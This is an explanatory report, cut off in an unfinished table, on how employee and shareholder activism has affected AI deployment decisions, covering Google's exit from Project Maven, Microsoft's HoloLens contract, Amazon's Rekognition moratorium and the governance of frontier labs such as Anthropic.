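# How well shareholder and employee activism has constrained AI deployment decisions

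## What employees and shareholders can do, and how to judge whether it worked

In shareholder and employee activism over AI deployment, people who own or work for a technology company try to change which customers it sells AI systems to, what those customers may do with them, and how quickly it builds new ones. Such campaigns became a regular feature of the industry in 2018, when Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Later campaigns targeted contracts with police forces, immigration agencies and foreign governments. Recently, employees have also tried to influence the pace of work at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

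Executives at companies that resist such pressure usually argue that elected governments should decide how armies and police use lawful technology, and that if one supplier withdraws, a less careful one will do the work.

### Who makes the decision

Executives decide whether to sell an AI system to a customer or release it to the public. Sales staff negotiate, lawyers and policy staff check the terms, and a large or contentious deal goes to the chief executive. The board of directors, which shareholders normally elect, can dismiss executives but rarely rules on individual customers.

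Anthropic has an unusual version of this chain because a trust picks most of its directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), explains that the directors supervise management, while executives and staff decide how to train, deploy and price Claude, the company's model. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Even people who can choose most of a board are therefore two steps away from a decision about a contract, and ordinary shareholders are no closer. Employees have no formal say in most companies, but they do the work that the decision requires.

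### What employees can use

The open letter is the easiest tool to use and the most common. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published one supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed in its early days. Google's parent Alphabet employed nearly 200,000 people, so fewer than one in a thousand had signed. At OpenAI, which employed fewer than 10,000, more than one in 250 had.

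So few people cannot stop a project, but their letter can show executives that some staff object and show staff that they are not alone. The signers of the February letter believed that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The organisers verified signatures and let people sign anonymously. Anonymity probably brought in more names, but it also kept executives from knowing whether a signer was someone the company would struggle to replace.

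Refusing to work on a project is riskier for an employee than only objecting to it. A manager can usually reassign one objector, so refusal affects the project only when many people join in or the objector has knowledge that few colleagues share. Resigning shows that an objection is serious, but an employee can do it only once, and it leaves the company with one fewer internal critic. If the strongest objectors keep leaving, the remaining staff will be less inclined to object.

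Leaks work by alerting outsiders such as journalists, legislators and shareholders, who can act on a contract only after learning that it exists. This matters in military work, which is often secret. The leaker risks dismissal and a lawsuit, and management often responds by letting fewer people see sensitive plans. Unlike a letter, a union is a standing organisation, with dues and officers, that survives its founders' departure. US labour law protects joint action over working conditions, so unions have firmer legal footing on pay and hours than on the choice of customers.

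An employee can also raise the matter privately with a senior colleague. A head of research who tells the chief executive that a team will not build something may achieve more than a petition with a thousand signatures. Such conversations leave little public record, so any count of successful campaigns probably misses some that worked.

Employees' leverage depends on how hard they are to replace. Few people have trained a frontier model, and one who leaves can take months of unwritten knowledge to a competitor. Their threats to leave are credible because competitors want to hire them. But engineers with more common skills do much of the work on a government cloud contract, and they are easier to replace because a large company has thousands of them.

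Layoffs weaken even a strong bargaining position, because employees who expect job cuts have reason to avoid being seen as troublemakers and would take longer to find another job. Job offers from rival companies make a threat to leave more credible, but they also draw objectors away. If an engineer moves to a company with the same military customer, the move doesn't change what that customer can buy. Large share grants that employees forfeit on leaving encourage them to stay.

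Anthropic also gives its employees a small formal role. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a class of stock for employees other than the co-founders that carries votes on "certain limited matters" but no claim on profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is a real power over how the company is governed, but it gives employees no vote on whom Anthropic supplies.

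### What shareholders can use

An investor who dislikes a contract can sell their shares. The shares pass to a buyer who minds less, and the sale affects the company only if enough other investors also sell to lower the price. Funds that track a stock index cannot easily sell their shares in a single company.

Large investors often prefer to talk privately with management. They can ask for changes that executives would resist in public, but outsiders rarely find out what either side said. This route has also become riskier for investors in the United States. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, revised its guidance on when investors who press management must file the longer disclosures required of those seeking to influence control of a company. *The 2026 Proxy Season*, a review by lawyers at Mayer Brown (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026),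 reports that many index-fund managers changed how they engage with companies as a result.

Shareholders can also vote against directors. Boards take this seriously because it threatens a member's seat, but it is an unclear way to object to one contract, since the vote might equally be a complaint about pay or the share price.

Shareholders can state their objection in an advisory proposal, a resolution that asks the board to do something but doesn't bind it, even if a majority votes in favour. Zepralka and colleagues counted 20 proposals about AI in the 2026 season of annual meetings, up from 12 in 2024, on subjects that included military uses, data privacy and the energy demands of data centres. Many requested more disclosure. Others asked for human rights due diligence, a process for finding out whether customers use a company's products to violate human rights and for acting on the findings.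 A company can agree to a report of this kind and continue selling as before.

### The life of a shareholder proposal

*Filing.* The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that Rule 14a-8 requires a public company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials, the papers it sends to investors before a vote. The required stake is low: $2,000 of the company's securities held for at least three years, $15,000 for two, or $25,000 for one, according to Haynes Boone's law firm summary, *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Shareholder Proposal Rule*. Each shareholder may submit one proposal of up to 500 words, including its supporting argument, according to another firm's guide, Carpenter Wellington's *Shareholder Proposals in Proxy Statements*. For a regular annual meeting, the company must receive the proposal at least 120 days before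 the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement.

A company may leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement if the proposal fails the procedural tests or falls under one of the exceptions in SEC Rule 14a-8. One exception covers "ordinary business", the everyday decisions that belong to management, and a company can argue that this includes its choice of customers. A proposal that ordered the company to cancel a contract would be easy to exclude on this ground, which helps explain why campaigners so often ask for a report instead. The company must still give notice, with its reasons, at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, according to BCLP's *SEC completes its exit from 14a-8 shareholder proposal debates* (2026).

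For decades, SEC staff told companies whether they agreed that a shareholder proposal could be excluded. They largely stopped doing so in November 2025, and stopped replying altogether with the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). A shareholder who thinks an exclusion is unlawful must now consider going to court. Zepralka and colleagues found that companies also took the risk of a lawsuit into account, and that they did not exclude proposals at a materially higher rate than before.

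Amazon's record suggests that having no referee to rule on exclusions still mattered. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four of them still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by the voting adviser Glass Lewis. A shareholder may also withdraw a proposal after the company offers part of what it asked for, so a missing vote can mean either a defeat or a settlement.

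A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies cannot study every ballot, so it pays a proxy adviser, usually ISS or the smaller Glass Lewis, to recommend how to vote. The adviser considers both the shareholder proposal and the argument against it that the board prints in the proxy statement. Advisers' influence has made them a political target. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on them, and in January 2026 a senior SEC official questioned whether an investment manager that routinely follows an adviser's standard recommendations has met its duty to clients.

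Most shareholder proposals on AI lose heavily. Support in 2026 ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%, according to Zepralka and colleagues. At Alphabet and Meta, a proposal the founders oppose is almost certain to fail, because dual-class share structures give the founders more votes per share than ordinary shareholders.

After a shareholder vote, directors may do what the proposal asks, publish something narrower, or do nothing. They can legally ignore a majority, but they may lose votes at their next election if they do. A losing proposal can still lead to talks with the board if enough large investors backed it. Its sponsor can also try again the following year, although the company may leave out a resubmitted proposal that got too little support in earlier votes.

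### Why the tools fit listed companies better than private labs

Every step of that process requires a company with publicly traded shares. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and police, all hold annual meetings where a small investor can force a vote on an issue. A private lab chooses its investors and negotiates rights with each of them. An outsider cannot buy $2,000 of its stock on an exchange, and Rule 14a-8 does not apply.

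OpenAI was still private in November 2026, when *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported its president Greg Brockman's forecast of when it could go public. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

A listing gives outside shareholders only slight influence over Anthropic. Its seven co-founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the trust elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google, which are among its strategic partners, hold stock that normally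 has no vote. Someone who bought $25,000 of shares on the first day of trading cannot file a shareholder proposal until November 2027, and the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) proposes abolishing, before then, the rule that governs such proposals.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports, citing two people familiar with the plan, that it was partly meant to insulate the founders from shareholders. There is a reasonable argument for this, since investors do not necessarily want caution, and a founder who turns down a profitable military contract may need protection from shareholders who would have taken it. But the plan would also protect a founder who signed such a contract from shareholders who objected. For now, pressure on a frontier lab's executives to show restraint is more likely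 to come from employees than from shareholders.

### Four questions to ask of every campaign

One test of activism is whether the company changed a decision, for example by ending a contract, narrowing its terms or holding back a product. A company that has only published principles or promised a review has not yet changed a decision, though it may later. Any change has to be compared with what the company would have done without the activism, since letting a trial project expire means little if nobody planned to renew it.

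Even when a company changes a decision after employees or shareholders object, the pressure may not have been the cause. Contracts also end because they lose money, the product works badly or the customer changes its mind. Executives have a motive to deny that a protest moved them, since admitting it would invite another, and organisers have a motive to claim that it did. Internal emails and accounts from people involved in the decision are better evidence than either side's press statements. It also helps to check when the decision was made and to compare the company with a similar one that faced no protest. If that company dropped the same kind of work in the same month, something other than the protest was probably involved.

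One test of success is whether the change lasts. A company that refuses a contract may bid at the next tender, and executives can rewrite their own policies. Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. By the time a company reverses itself, the employees who won the concession may have left, and those who remain have to organise again from scratch.

Finally, did another supplier take over the work (substitution)? This matters because a government agency usually wants a capability and cares little which company provides it. Deployment is still somewhat constrained if the replacement arrives late, costs more or comes with tighter limits. An employee who wanted only to avoid taking part in the work has succeeded either way, but the people the agency uses the system on may notice no difference.

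A protest can change a company's decision for years but interrupt the use of a technology only briefly, as an invented case shows. Larkfield, a software company with 4,000 employees, supplies a border agency with a system that matches faces in camera footage. Six hundred employees sign a letter and two senior engineers resign. The chief executive, who had meant to renew the contract, tells the board that the company can no longer staff it, and Larkfield stays out of border work for the next ten years. The protest has caused a lasting change in Larkfield's decision. However, a competitor connects equivalent software to the same cameras four months after Larkfield leaves, so travellers are free of face matching only for those months. The campaign would have achieved much more if Larkfield and one competitor had been the only companies able to build the system and employees at both had refused.

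## 2018 to 2019: Google leaves Project Maven while other companies keep their military contracts

Project Maven began in 2017 as the Pentagon's first major effort to bring technology companies' AI into military operations. The armed forces had about 1,100 drones, whose cameras collected vast amounts of footage. According to The Intercept (2018), the Pentagon asked bidders for machine-learning software that would help analysts interpret the images and so improve the targeting of air strikes against the Islamic State. The software labelled buildings and other objects. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that the software did not select targets or order strikes.

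Google won a share of the Project Maven work in September 2017 but did not announce it. Its contract was with ECS Federal, a Virginia company that was the Pentagon's main contractor on the project, and it barred press releases unless both companies agreed.

The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) shows why Google wanted such a small contract. Aileen Black, a member of its defence sales team, valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept read that figure as Google's expected revenue, though Black's wording could also mean the whole programme's budget. She called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, which was worth far more, and wrote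 that the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification Google needed to compete for that work.

In the email chain, Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the contract would be "red meat to the media". Black expected the news to leak and suggested that Google announce the contract on its own terms, but Google did not.

### From the leak to the decision

Many Google employees learned of the contract in March 2018 from news reports in Gizmodo and The Intercept, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. In an open letter, they asked Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". More than 4,000 people signed, roughly one in twenty of Alphabet's 85,000 employees at the time. Objectors also had an online forum called Maven Conscientious Objectors,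 where Reuters read internal messages, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, tried to calm them by telling a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported that some employees had resigned by the middle of May. The total eventually reached about a dozen. More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own. On 31 May The Intercept published the sales team's emails, which gave much larger figures.

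The next day, Greene told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes a Gizmodo report in which three people described her reasons. Greene said that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that Google had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively.

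This is unusually good evidence that pressure changed a decision. Greene had led the push into government cloud services, so she had strong reason to want a renewal, and the emails show that her sales staff expected the work to grow. She also gave her explanation at an internal meeting, where she had less reason to offer a story meant for the press. It is harder to tell how much of the pressure came from employees. "Backlash" also covers hostile news coverage, which executives had feared since the previous September. But the staff revolt gave journalists much of their material, so the two sources of pressure are hard to separate.

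Google conceded less than employees had demanded in their letter. It worked on Maven for another nine months, and Greene did not promise that the company would avoid other military AI contracts.

### The AI Principles and JEDI

Google answered the demand for a policy in June 2018 with *AI at Google: our principles*. Alongside seven general objectives, it listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

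- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- anything designed for ends that conflict with generally recognised human rights or international law.

The company added that it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

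The employees had asked for a ban on all warfare technology, but the second exclusion was much narrower because it depended on a technology's "principal purpose". Software that sorts drone footage for analysts is mainly for intelligence work, even if an air strike follows, so Google could have argued that Maven itself was permissible. Google also kept the power to interpret and change the list. The weapons and surveillance exclusions lasted until 2025.

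The principles were soon a factor in a decision about a much bigger contract. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, was a plan to move the Pentagon's computing to a single company's cloud, at a cost of up to $10 billion over ten years. Google's sales staff had linked this contract to Maven. In October 2018 Google said that it would not bid, and Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* reported its two reasons. Google could not be sure that the work would align with its AI Principles, and parts of the contract required government certifications that it did not hold.

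The second reason makes JEDI a weaker success for the protesters than Maven. A company without the right certifications might well have lost, and withdrawing on principle looks better than losing. According to GZERO Media, Google also said it would have bid for parts of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. Still, the principles existed only because of the Maven protest, so employees had at least made it harder for Google to bid.

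The Pentagon still had other suppliers to choose from after Google withdrew. By July 2019 the finalists for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract, were Amazon and Microsoft (Superville and O'Brien, 2019, *Lawmakers to Trump*). Microsoft won, Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021. In December 2022 it divided the replacement contract among four companies, including Google, which had stayed out of the Pentagon's main cloud programme for about four years. The new contract had the multi-supplier terms Google had wanted in 2018.

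### Who took over Maven

Other suppliers were eager to replace Google. The Center for Public Integrity found that more than a dozen large defence firms approached Pentagon officials after the June announcement. One month after the news of Google's role broke, the Pentagon had already allocated a further $100 million to the programme.

Google helped hand Project Maven over to another company. In March 2019 The Intercept obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, without Google's specialised AI services (The Intercept, 2019). Walker wrote that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. It was consistent with the AI Principles, under which Google weighs whether it is building a custom system or supplying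 a general-purpose tool, but an employee who had wanted no part in drone warfare could reasonably feel cheated. That July some employees complained that Google was still helping to bring AI to the Pentagon and the police by supporting other firms (The Intercept, 2019).

Palantir later became Maven's main software supplier, and the programme grew well beyond labelling drone video. By early 2024 US forces were using it to help identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's five-year contract, which runs until 2029, to about $1.3 billion. That allows for roughly $250 million a year, the spending level Black forecast in 2017.

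Other contractors therefore fully replaced Google. Google worked until the contract expired and arranged the transition with the Pentagon, so the protest may not have interrupted the programme. The protest did keep Google's best AI researchers out of the work during those years, but the public record does not show whether Maven developed more slowly without them.

### The campaigns that failed in the same months

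Employees at Microsoft and Amazon raised similar objections without success. In October 2018 an unidentified group of Microsoft employees urged the company not to bid for JEDI, partly because they feared lethal uses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied on 26 October in a blog post defending the bid, according to Defense One's *Microsoft bids on JEDI, declares commitment to DOD tech* (2018). Amazon was also bidding. Its staff had objected to selling face-recognition software to the police, but its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, told a conference that month that the company would keep supporting the Pentagon.

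The HoloLens campaign was the most direct test of whether Google's employees had set a precedent. HoloLens is a Microsoft headset that overlays computer images on what the wearer sees. In November 2018 the US Army awarded Microsoft a $479 million contract to develop a military version with night vision and features for targeting and recognising threats. The Army could eventually buy more than 100,000 headsets. The procurement documents listed "increased lethality" as one aim.

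The following February a group of employees demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract. They also wanted the company to stop developing weapons, to publish a policy on acceptable uses and to appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce it. More than 50 of Microsoft's over 130,000 employees had signed when BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* appeared, and organisers soon counted more than 100. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly defended the contract within days, and the company kept it.

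In 2021 the Army expanded the project into a production deal worth up to $22 billion. Soldiers who tested the headset reported headaches and nausea, and in 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a defence company. The headset's problems explain the handover better than the employees' 2019 letter opposing the contract.

The protests differed most obviously in size. About one in twenty Google employees signed the Maven letter, while about one in a thousand Microsoft employees signed the HoloLens letter. The companies' histories help explain the gap. Google had avoided most military work and had once used the slogan "Don't be evil", so many of its engineers had joined without expecting to do any. Microsoft had supplied the Pentagon for four decades, so anyone who strongly objected to that had reason to work elsewhere.

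Microsoft's employees were also asking for a bigger concession. Google could let a small contract run out without breaking a promise to the customer, while Microsoft would have had to cancel a large one three months after winning it. Smith and Nadella had already defended military work in public, so backing down would have embarrassed them. Google's leaders had hidden their contract and played down its value, which left them with little credibility when the details came out. All these differences made Google more likely than Microsoft to give in, so comparing the two companies can't show which difference mattered most.

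### Who should decide

Microsoft's leaders also objected in principle to giving employees a veto, because voters choose the government that decides how to defend the country. In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), Smith stressed that civilian authorities control the US armed forces through the executive branch, Congress and the courts. Citizens who dislike a drone programme can vote against the politicians who fund it, but they cannot vote out several thousand engineers. Those engineers also don't represent the public, since they are better paid than most voters and some are citizens of other countries.

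Nadella told CNN (2019) that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He said it was not a matter of "50 people or 100 people or even 100,000 people in a company". Since 100,000 people would have been most of Microsoft's workforce, by his reasoning even a protest much larger than the HoloLens letter should not decide the question.

The principle protects people of every political opinion. If engineers may block a drone programme because they think it is immoral, engineers elsewhere may block a vaccination programme or weapons for an ally under attack. Public policy would then depend on the convictions of the people with scarce skills.

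Smith also argued that withdrawal would achieve little. Governments were already debating autonomous weapons, and he thought the rules would be worse if the people who understood the technology left the discussion. Employees who objected could ask to move to other work. Bezos put more weight on the national interest and, according to CNN's *Jeff Bezos* (2018), warned that the United States would be in trouble if large technology companies abandoned its military. He said that leaders had to make the right decision "even when it's unpopular".

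By 2026 the Pentagon was using the same argument against executives. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said one company could not control the US military's rules and policies. He was talking about Anthropic's refusal to loosen its limits on military use. If he is right, a chief executive has no more standing to set such limits than a group of engineers does.

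The argument is convincing about who should command the armed forces, but it does not follow that any particular company must supply them. Companies also decline public contracts for ordinary commercial reasons, which is not considered a veto. A refusal resembles a veto only when the government cannot get the capability elsewhere. The Pentagon could easily replace Google on Maven, so the protesters ended Google's participation but did not limit what the Pentagon could do. The argument is strongest against employees of a company whose technology no other company can match, and those employees also have the most power to change what a government can do.

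It also assumes that voters and their representatives know enough to exercise control. Maven's contract terms helped keep Google's role out of public view for six months, until a leak revealed it.

Microsoft's employees replied that they had not consented: "We did not sign up to develop weapons ..." Before the Army contract existed, many engineers had worked on HoloLens believing it would help architects design buildings or teach people to perform surgery. Smith's offer to let employees transfer did not help them, because they had already done the work. On future projects, an employee can ask to move only if managers disclose what the project is for.

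This is a good answer to the offer of a transfer, and it matters more for AI than for most products because one general-purpose system can have many uses its builders never discussed. But it cannot justify everything the employees asked for. Almost any successful software ends up in military hands, and a company could hardly sell Windows if each engineer had to approve each customer. The signers partly recognised this, since they accepted that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before and objected to developing weapons. The consciences of colleagues who wanted to build the headset also mattered. The argument from consent supports employees' right to know what a project is for and to refuse it without punishment. To justify cancelling the contract for everyone, the employees also had to show that the headset itself was wrong, and elected governments have a stronger claim than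 employees to decide that.

### The effects that lasted until 2026

The Maven protest became a model for later campaigns. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to reject a classified military AI contract, and the organisers drew directly on the 2018 movement, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

Google's management had also learned from 2018. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who shares the reporter's surname and resigned over Maven. She said the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Google also dismissed several organisers of later protests. She thinks layoffs across the industry have weakened employees further. The 2026 letter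 eventually drew about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total, and Google signed the contract anyway.

The protest also hurt Google's standing with some Pentagon officials. In March 2026 *The New York Times* reported in *Google Sits Pretty as A.I. Rivals Compete for Pentagon Favor*, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that some officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018. A former official said some in the administration feared Google might pull out again even if it agreed to broad military use of its AI. Several Google researchers had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which reminded officials of the earlier protests.

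These accounts are anonymous, and officials who are negotiating with a supplier have a motive to sound doubtful about it. The reluctance was not strong enough to shut Google out. In the same month, the Pentagon began introducing Google's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, across a workforce of three million. The agents ran on unclassified networks at first, but Michael said in Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that classified use would follow.

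Even so, it is remarkable that Google's departure from a contract worth $15 million to the company still worried the customer eight years later. That worry may not have helped the employees' cause, because a customer who expects a supplier to walk out has good reason to insist on "any lawful use" terms. These terms let the government use a model for anything the law allows and leave the supplier fewer grounds to object later.

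## 2018 to 2026: Campaigns against AI for police and immigration agencies

In May 2018, while Google employees were protesting against Project Maven, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was selling face recognition to American police forces. The service, Rekognition, compares faces in different pictures and estimates how likely they are to belong to the same person. A detective can submit a still from a shop's security camera and get the closest matches from a collection of mugshots. Customers pay by the image through Amazon's cloud, so even a small force can afford it.

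The early users of Rekognition were the police in Orlando, Florida, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. The sheriff's office promised not to use it for "mass or real-time surveillance", which state law and the office's own policy prohibited, according to Detrick (2018). Campaigners worried about police forces with no such rules.

### Amazon refuses for two years

On 18 June 2018 the ACLU's Washington branch delivered a letter in which Amazon shareholders demanded that the company stop providing face recognition to governments. The branch delivered it with more than 150,000 petition signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations, according to the ACLU's *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018).

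Amazon employees wrote to Bezos the same week, asking him to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement and to remove Palantir from Amazon's cloud, as Gray reported in *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement* (2018). Palantir made software for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people living in the country illegally. Privacy SOS reported over 100 signers, and by October there were more than 450, according to The Sociable's *'450 Amazon employees tell Bezos to kick Palantir off AWS'* (2018). Amazon then had more than 550,000 employees, so fewer than one in a thousand had signed, though most of the others worked in warehouses and did not build software.

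Amazon kept selling Rekognition, and its managers argued that the software helped rescue trafficked children and solve crimes, that the company could cut off customers who misused it, and that legislators should write the rules for its use. Andy Jassy, who ran the cloud business, was still defending police use in February 2020, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*.

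Amazon shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition in May 2019. The company had tried to keep them off the ballot, but the SEC told it in April that it had to allow them, according to CNN (2019). One proposal asked the board to stop selling Rekognition to governments unless an outside evaluation found that it did not contribute to violations of civil and human rights. The other asked only for an independent study of those risks. The board opposed both.

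The sales ban won 2.42% of the vote and the study 27.55%, according to GeekWire's calculation from Amazon's regulatory filing, which counts abstentions as votes against. Bezos controlled about 16% of the shares. If he voted all of them against the study, it won roughly 36% of the votes cast by shareholders other than founders and executives. These outside investors were therefore far more willing to support a study of whether the product did harm than to end the sales before that was known. Support for this kind of study kept growing and reached 40.69% in 2022, according to the sponsors of a later proposal, writing on the investor network PRI.

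### Why Amazon stopped in June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. On 8 June, Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill that would have limited federal use of face recognition. IBM told Congress the same day that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced on 10 June that it would suspend police use of Rekognition for one year, and Microsoft followed on 11 June.

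Amazon explained its decision in two short paragraphs, saying that it had long asked for regulation, that Congress now "appears ready to take on this challenge", and that a year might give legislators enough time. AWSInsider (2020) noted that the company did not mention the protests.

In early 2020 Amazon consulted police customers and civil society groups and rewrote its legal terms to require more disclosure from forces that used Rekognition, as it later told shareholders. Companies do not usually spend months writing rules for customers they are about to drop, which suggests Amazon was not yet planning to leave the police market. Its plans changed that spring, two years after the employees' letter and a year after the shareholder vote. Shareholders voted on Rekognition again on 27 May, but Amazon had disregarded a similar vote before.

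The other companies' behaviour also suggests that Amazon was not responding mainly to its own staff and shareholders. IBM and Microsoft had not faced the same campaign over police face recognition, yet both made announcements within a day or two of Amazon's. All three companies faced the national protests and the bill. IBM's announcement probably also put pressure on Amazon by making its silence more conspicuous.

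By then, published research had made Rekognition hard to defend. In January 2019 Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, and her colleague Deborah Raji reported that it had mistaken darker-skinned women for men in 31% of test images but made almost no errors on light-skinned faces, as TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* recounts. Amazon replied, correctly, that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching two faces. But the ACLU had tested matching in 2018, and Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. Amazon responded that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting of 80%, while Amazon advised police to use 99%. These results did not stop sales when they appeared, but they became much more damaging once the country was arguing about how the police treat Black people.

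Amazon acknowledged only the prospect of legislation as a cause of the pause. That is plausible, because a company that expects a law has reason to avoid being its main target and to be on good terms with the people drafting it. The explanation also makes Amazon look good by presenting the pause as help for Congress.

Most likely the protests forced Amazon to act in June 2020, and the two-year campaign determined what it gave up. Without the ACLU's disclosure, few people would have known that Amazon supplied the police. Access Now, a digital rights group and one of the campaigners, attributed the decision to "years of pressure by civil society groups, investors, and other advocates", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Employees and shareholders contributed to that pressure, but nobody outside Amazon can say how much they influenced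 the decision, because there is no known account from Amazon like Diane Greene's explanation to Google's cloud staff.

The concession also cost Amazon little revenue. Orlando had ended its trial in 2019, and Washington County had paid only a few dollars a month for its searches.

IBM made the broadest promise, withdrawing a whole type of product. But the promise covered only "general purpose" software, and in 2023 IBM took a contract to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office that included face matching. Brad Smith said Microsoft did not sell face recognition to American police and had no plans to until there was a national law. Amazon was the only one of the three known to be giving up current police users.

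### What the moratorium covers in 2026

Some advocacy groups called the one-year pause a "public relations stunt", as Thorbecke reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (2020). The pause has lasted longer than they expected. Amazon extended it "until further notice" in May 2021 without explanation, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The extension was consistent with Amazon's original reason for the pause, since Congress had not passed a law.

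The moratorium was still in the service terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updated on 11 May 2026. Police departments may not use Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, though they may use it to find missing people. The ban does not cover Rekognition's other features, such as recognising objects in video.

The same terms set separate rules for any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must make any decision that affects someone's liberty, the agency must publicly disclose how it uses the software, and sustained surveillance of one person requires independent review, such as a warrant, except in emergencies. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency. Amazon therefore appears to treat "police departments" as a narrower group, which would leave federal investigators free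 to use the product.

In January 2024 the news outlet FedScoop found that the FBI was beginning to use Rekognition under the name Project Tyr. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would clarify whether the project included face recognition (*Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*). Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, has alleged in a British lawsuit that the company sold face recognition to police in the United Kingdom after 2020. Amazon says it has kept the moratorium worldwide (Biometric Update, *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*).

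American police had never depended on Amazon for face recognition, and they continued to get it from specialist companies such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. Two weeks after Amazon's announcement, the ACLU publicised the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested that January because of a false match by software from DataWorks Plus, a smaller contractor. Amazon's decision has lasted more than six years, but it removed only one of many suppliers. A law against police use would have applied to all of them, as San Francisco's 2019 ban on face recognition by city agencies did.

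### The immigration petitions of 2018 and 2019

In the spring and summer of 2018, the Trump administration separated thousands of children from their parents at the Mexican border. Employees of several technology companies then looked up what their employers sold to ICE and to Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

| Company | What employees asked for | Signatures | Management's answer | What happened to the work |
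|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, June 2018 | Cancel a $19.4 million cloud contract with ICE | More than 100 in the first days | Satya Nadella condemned family separation but said the contract covered email, calendars and documents | Continued |
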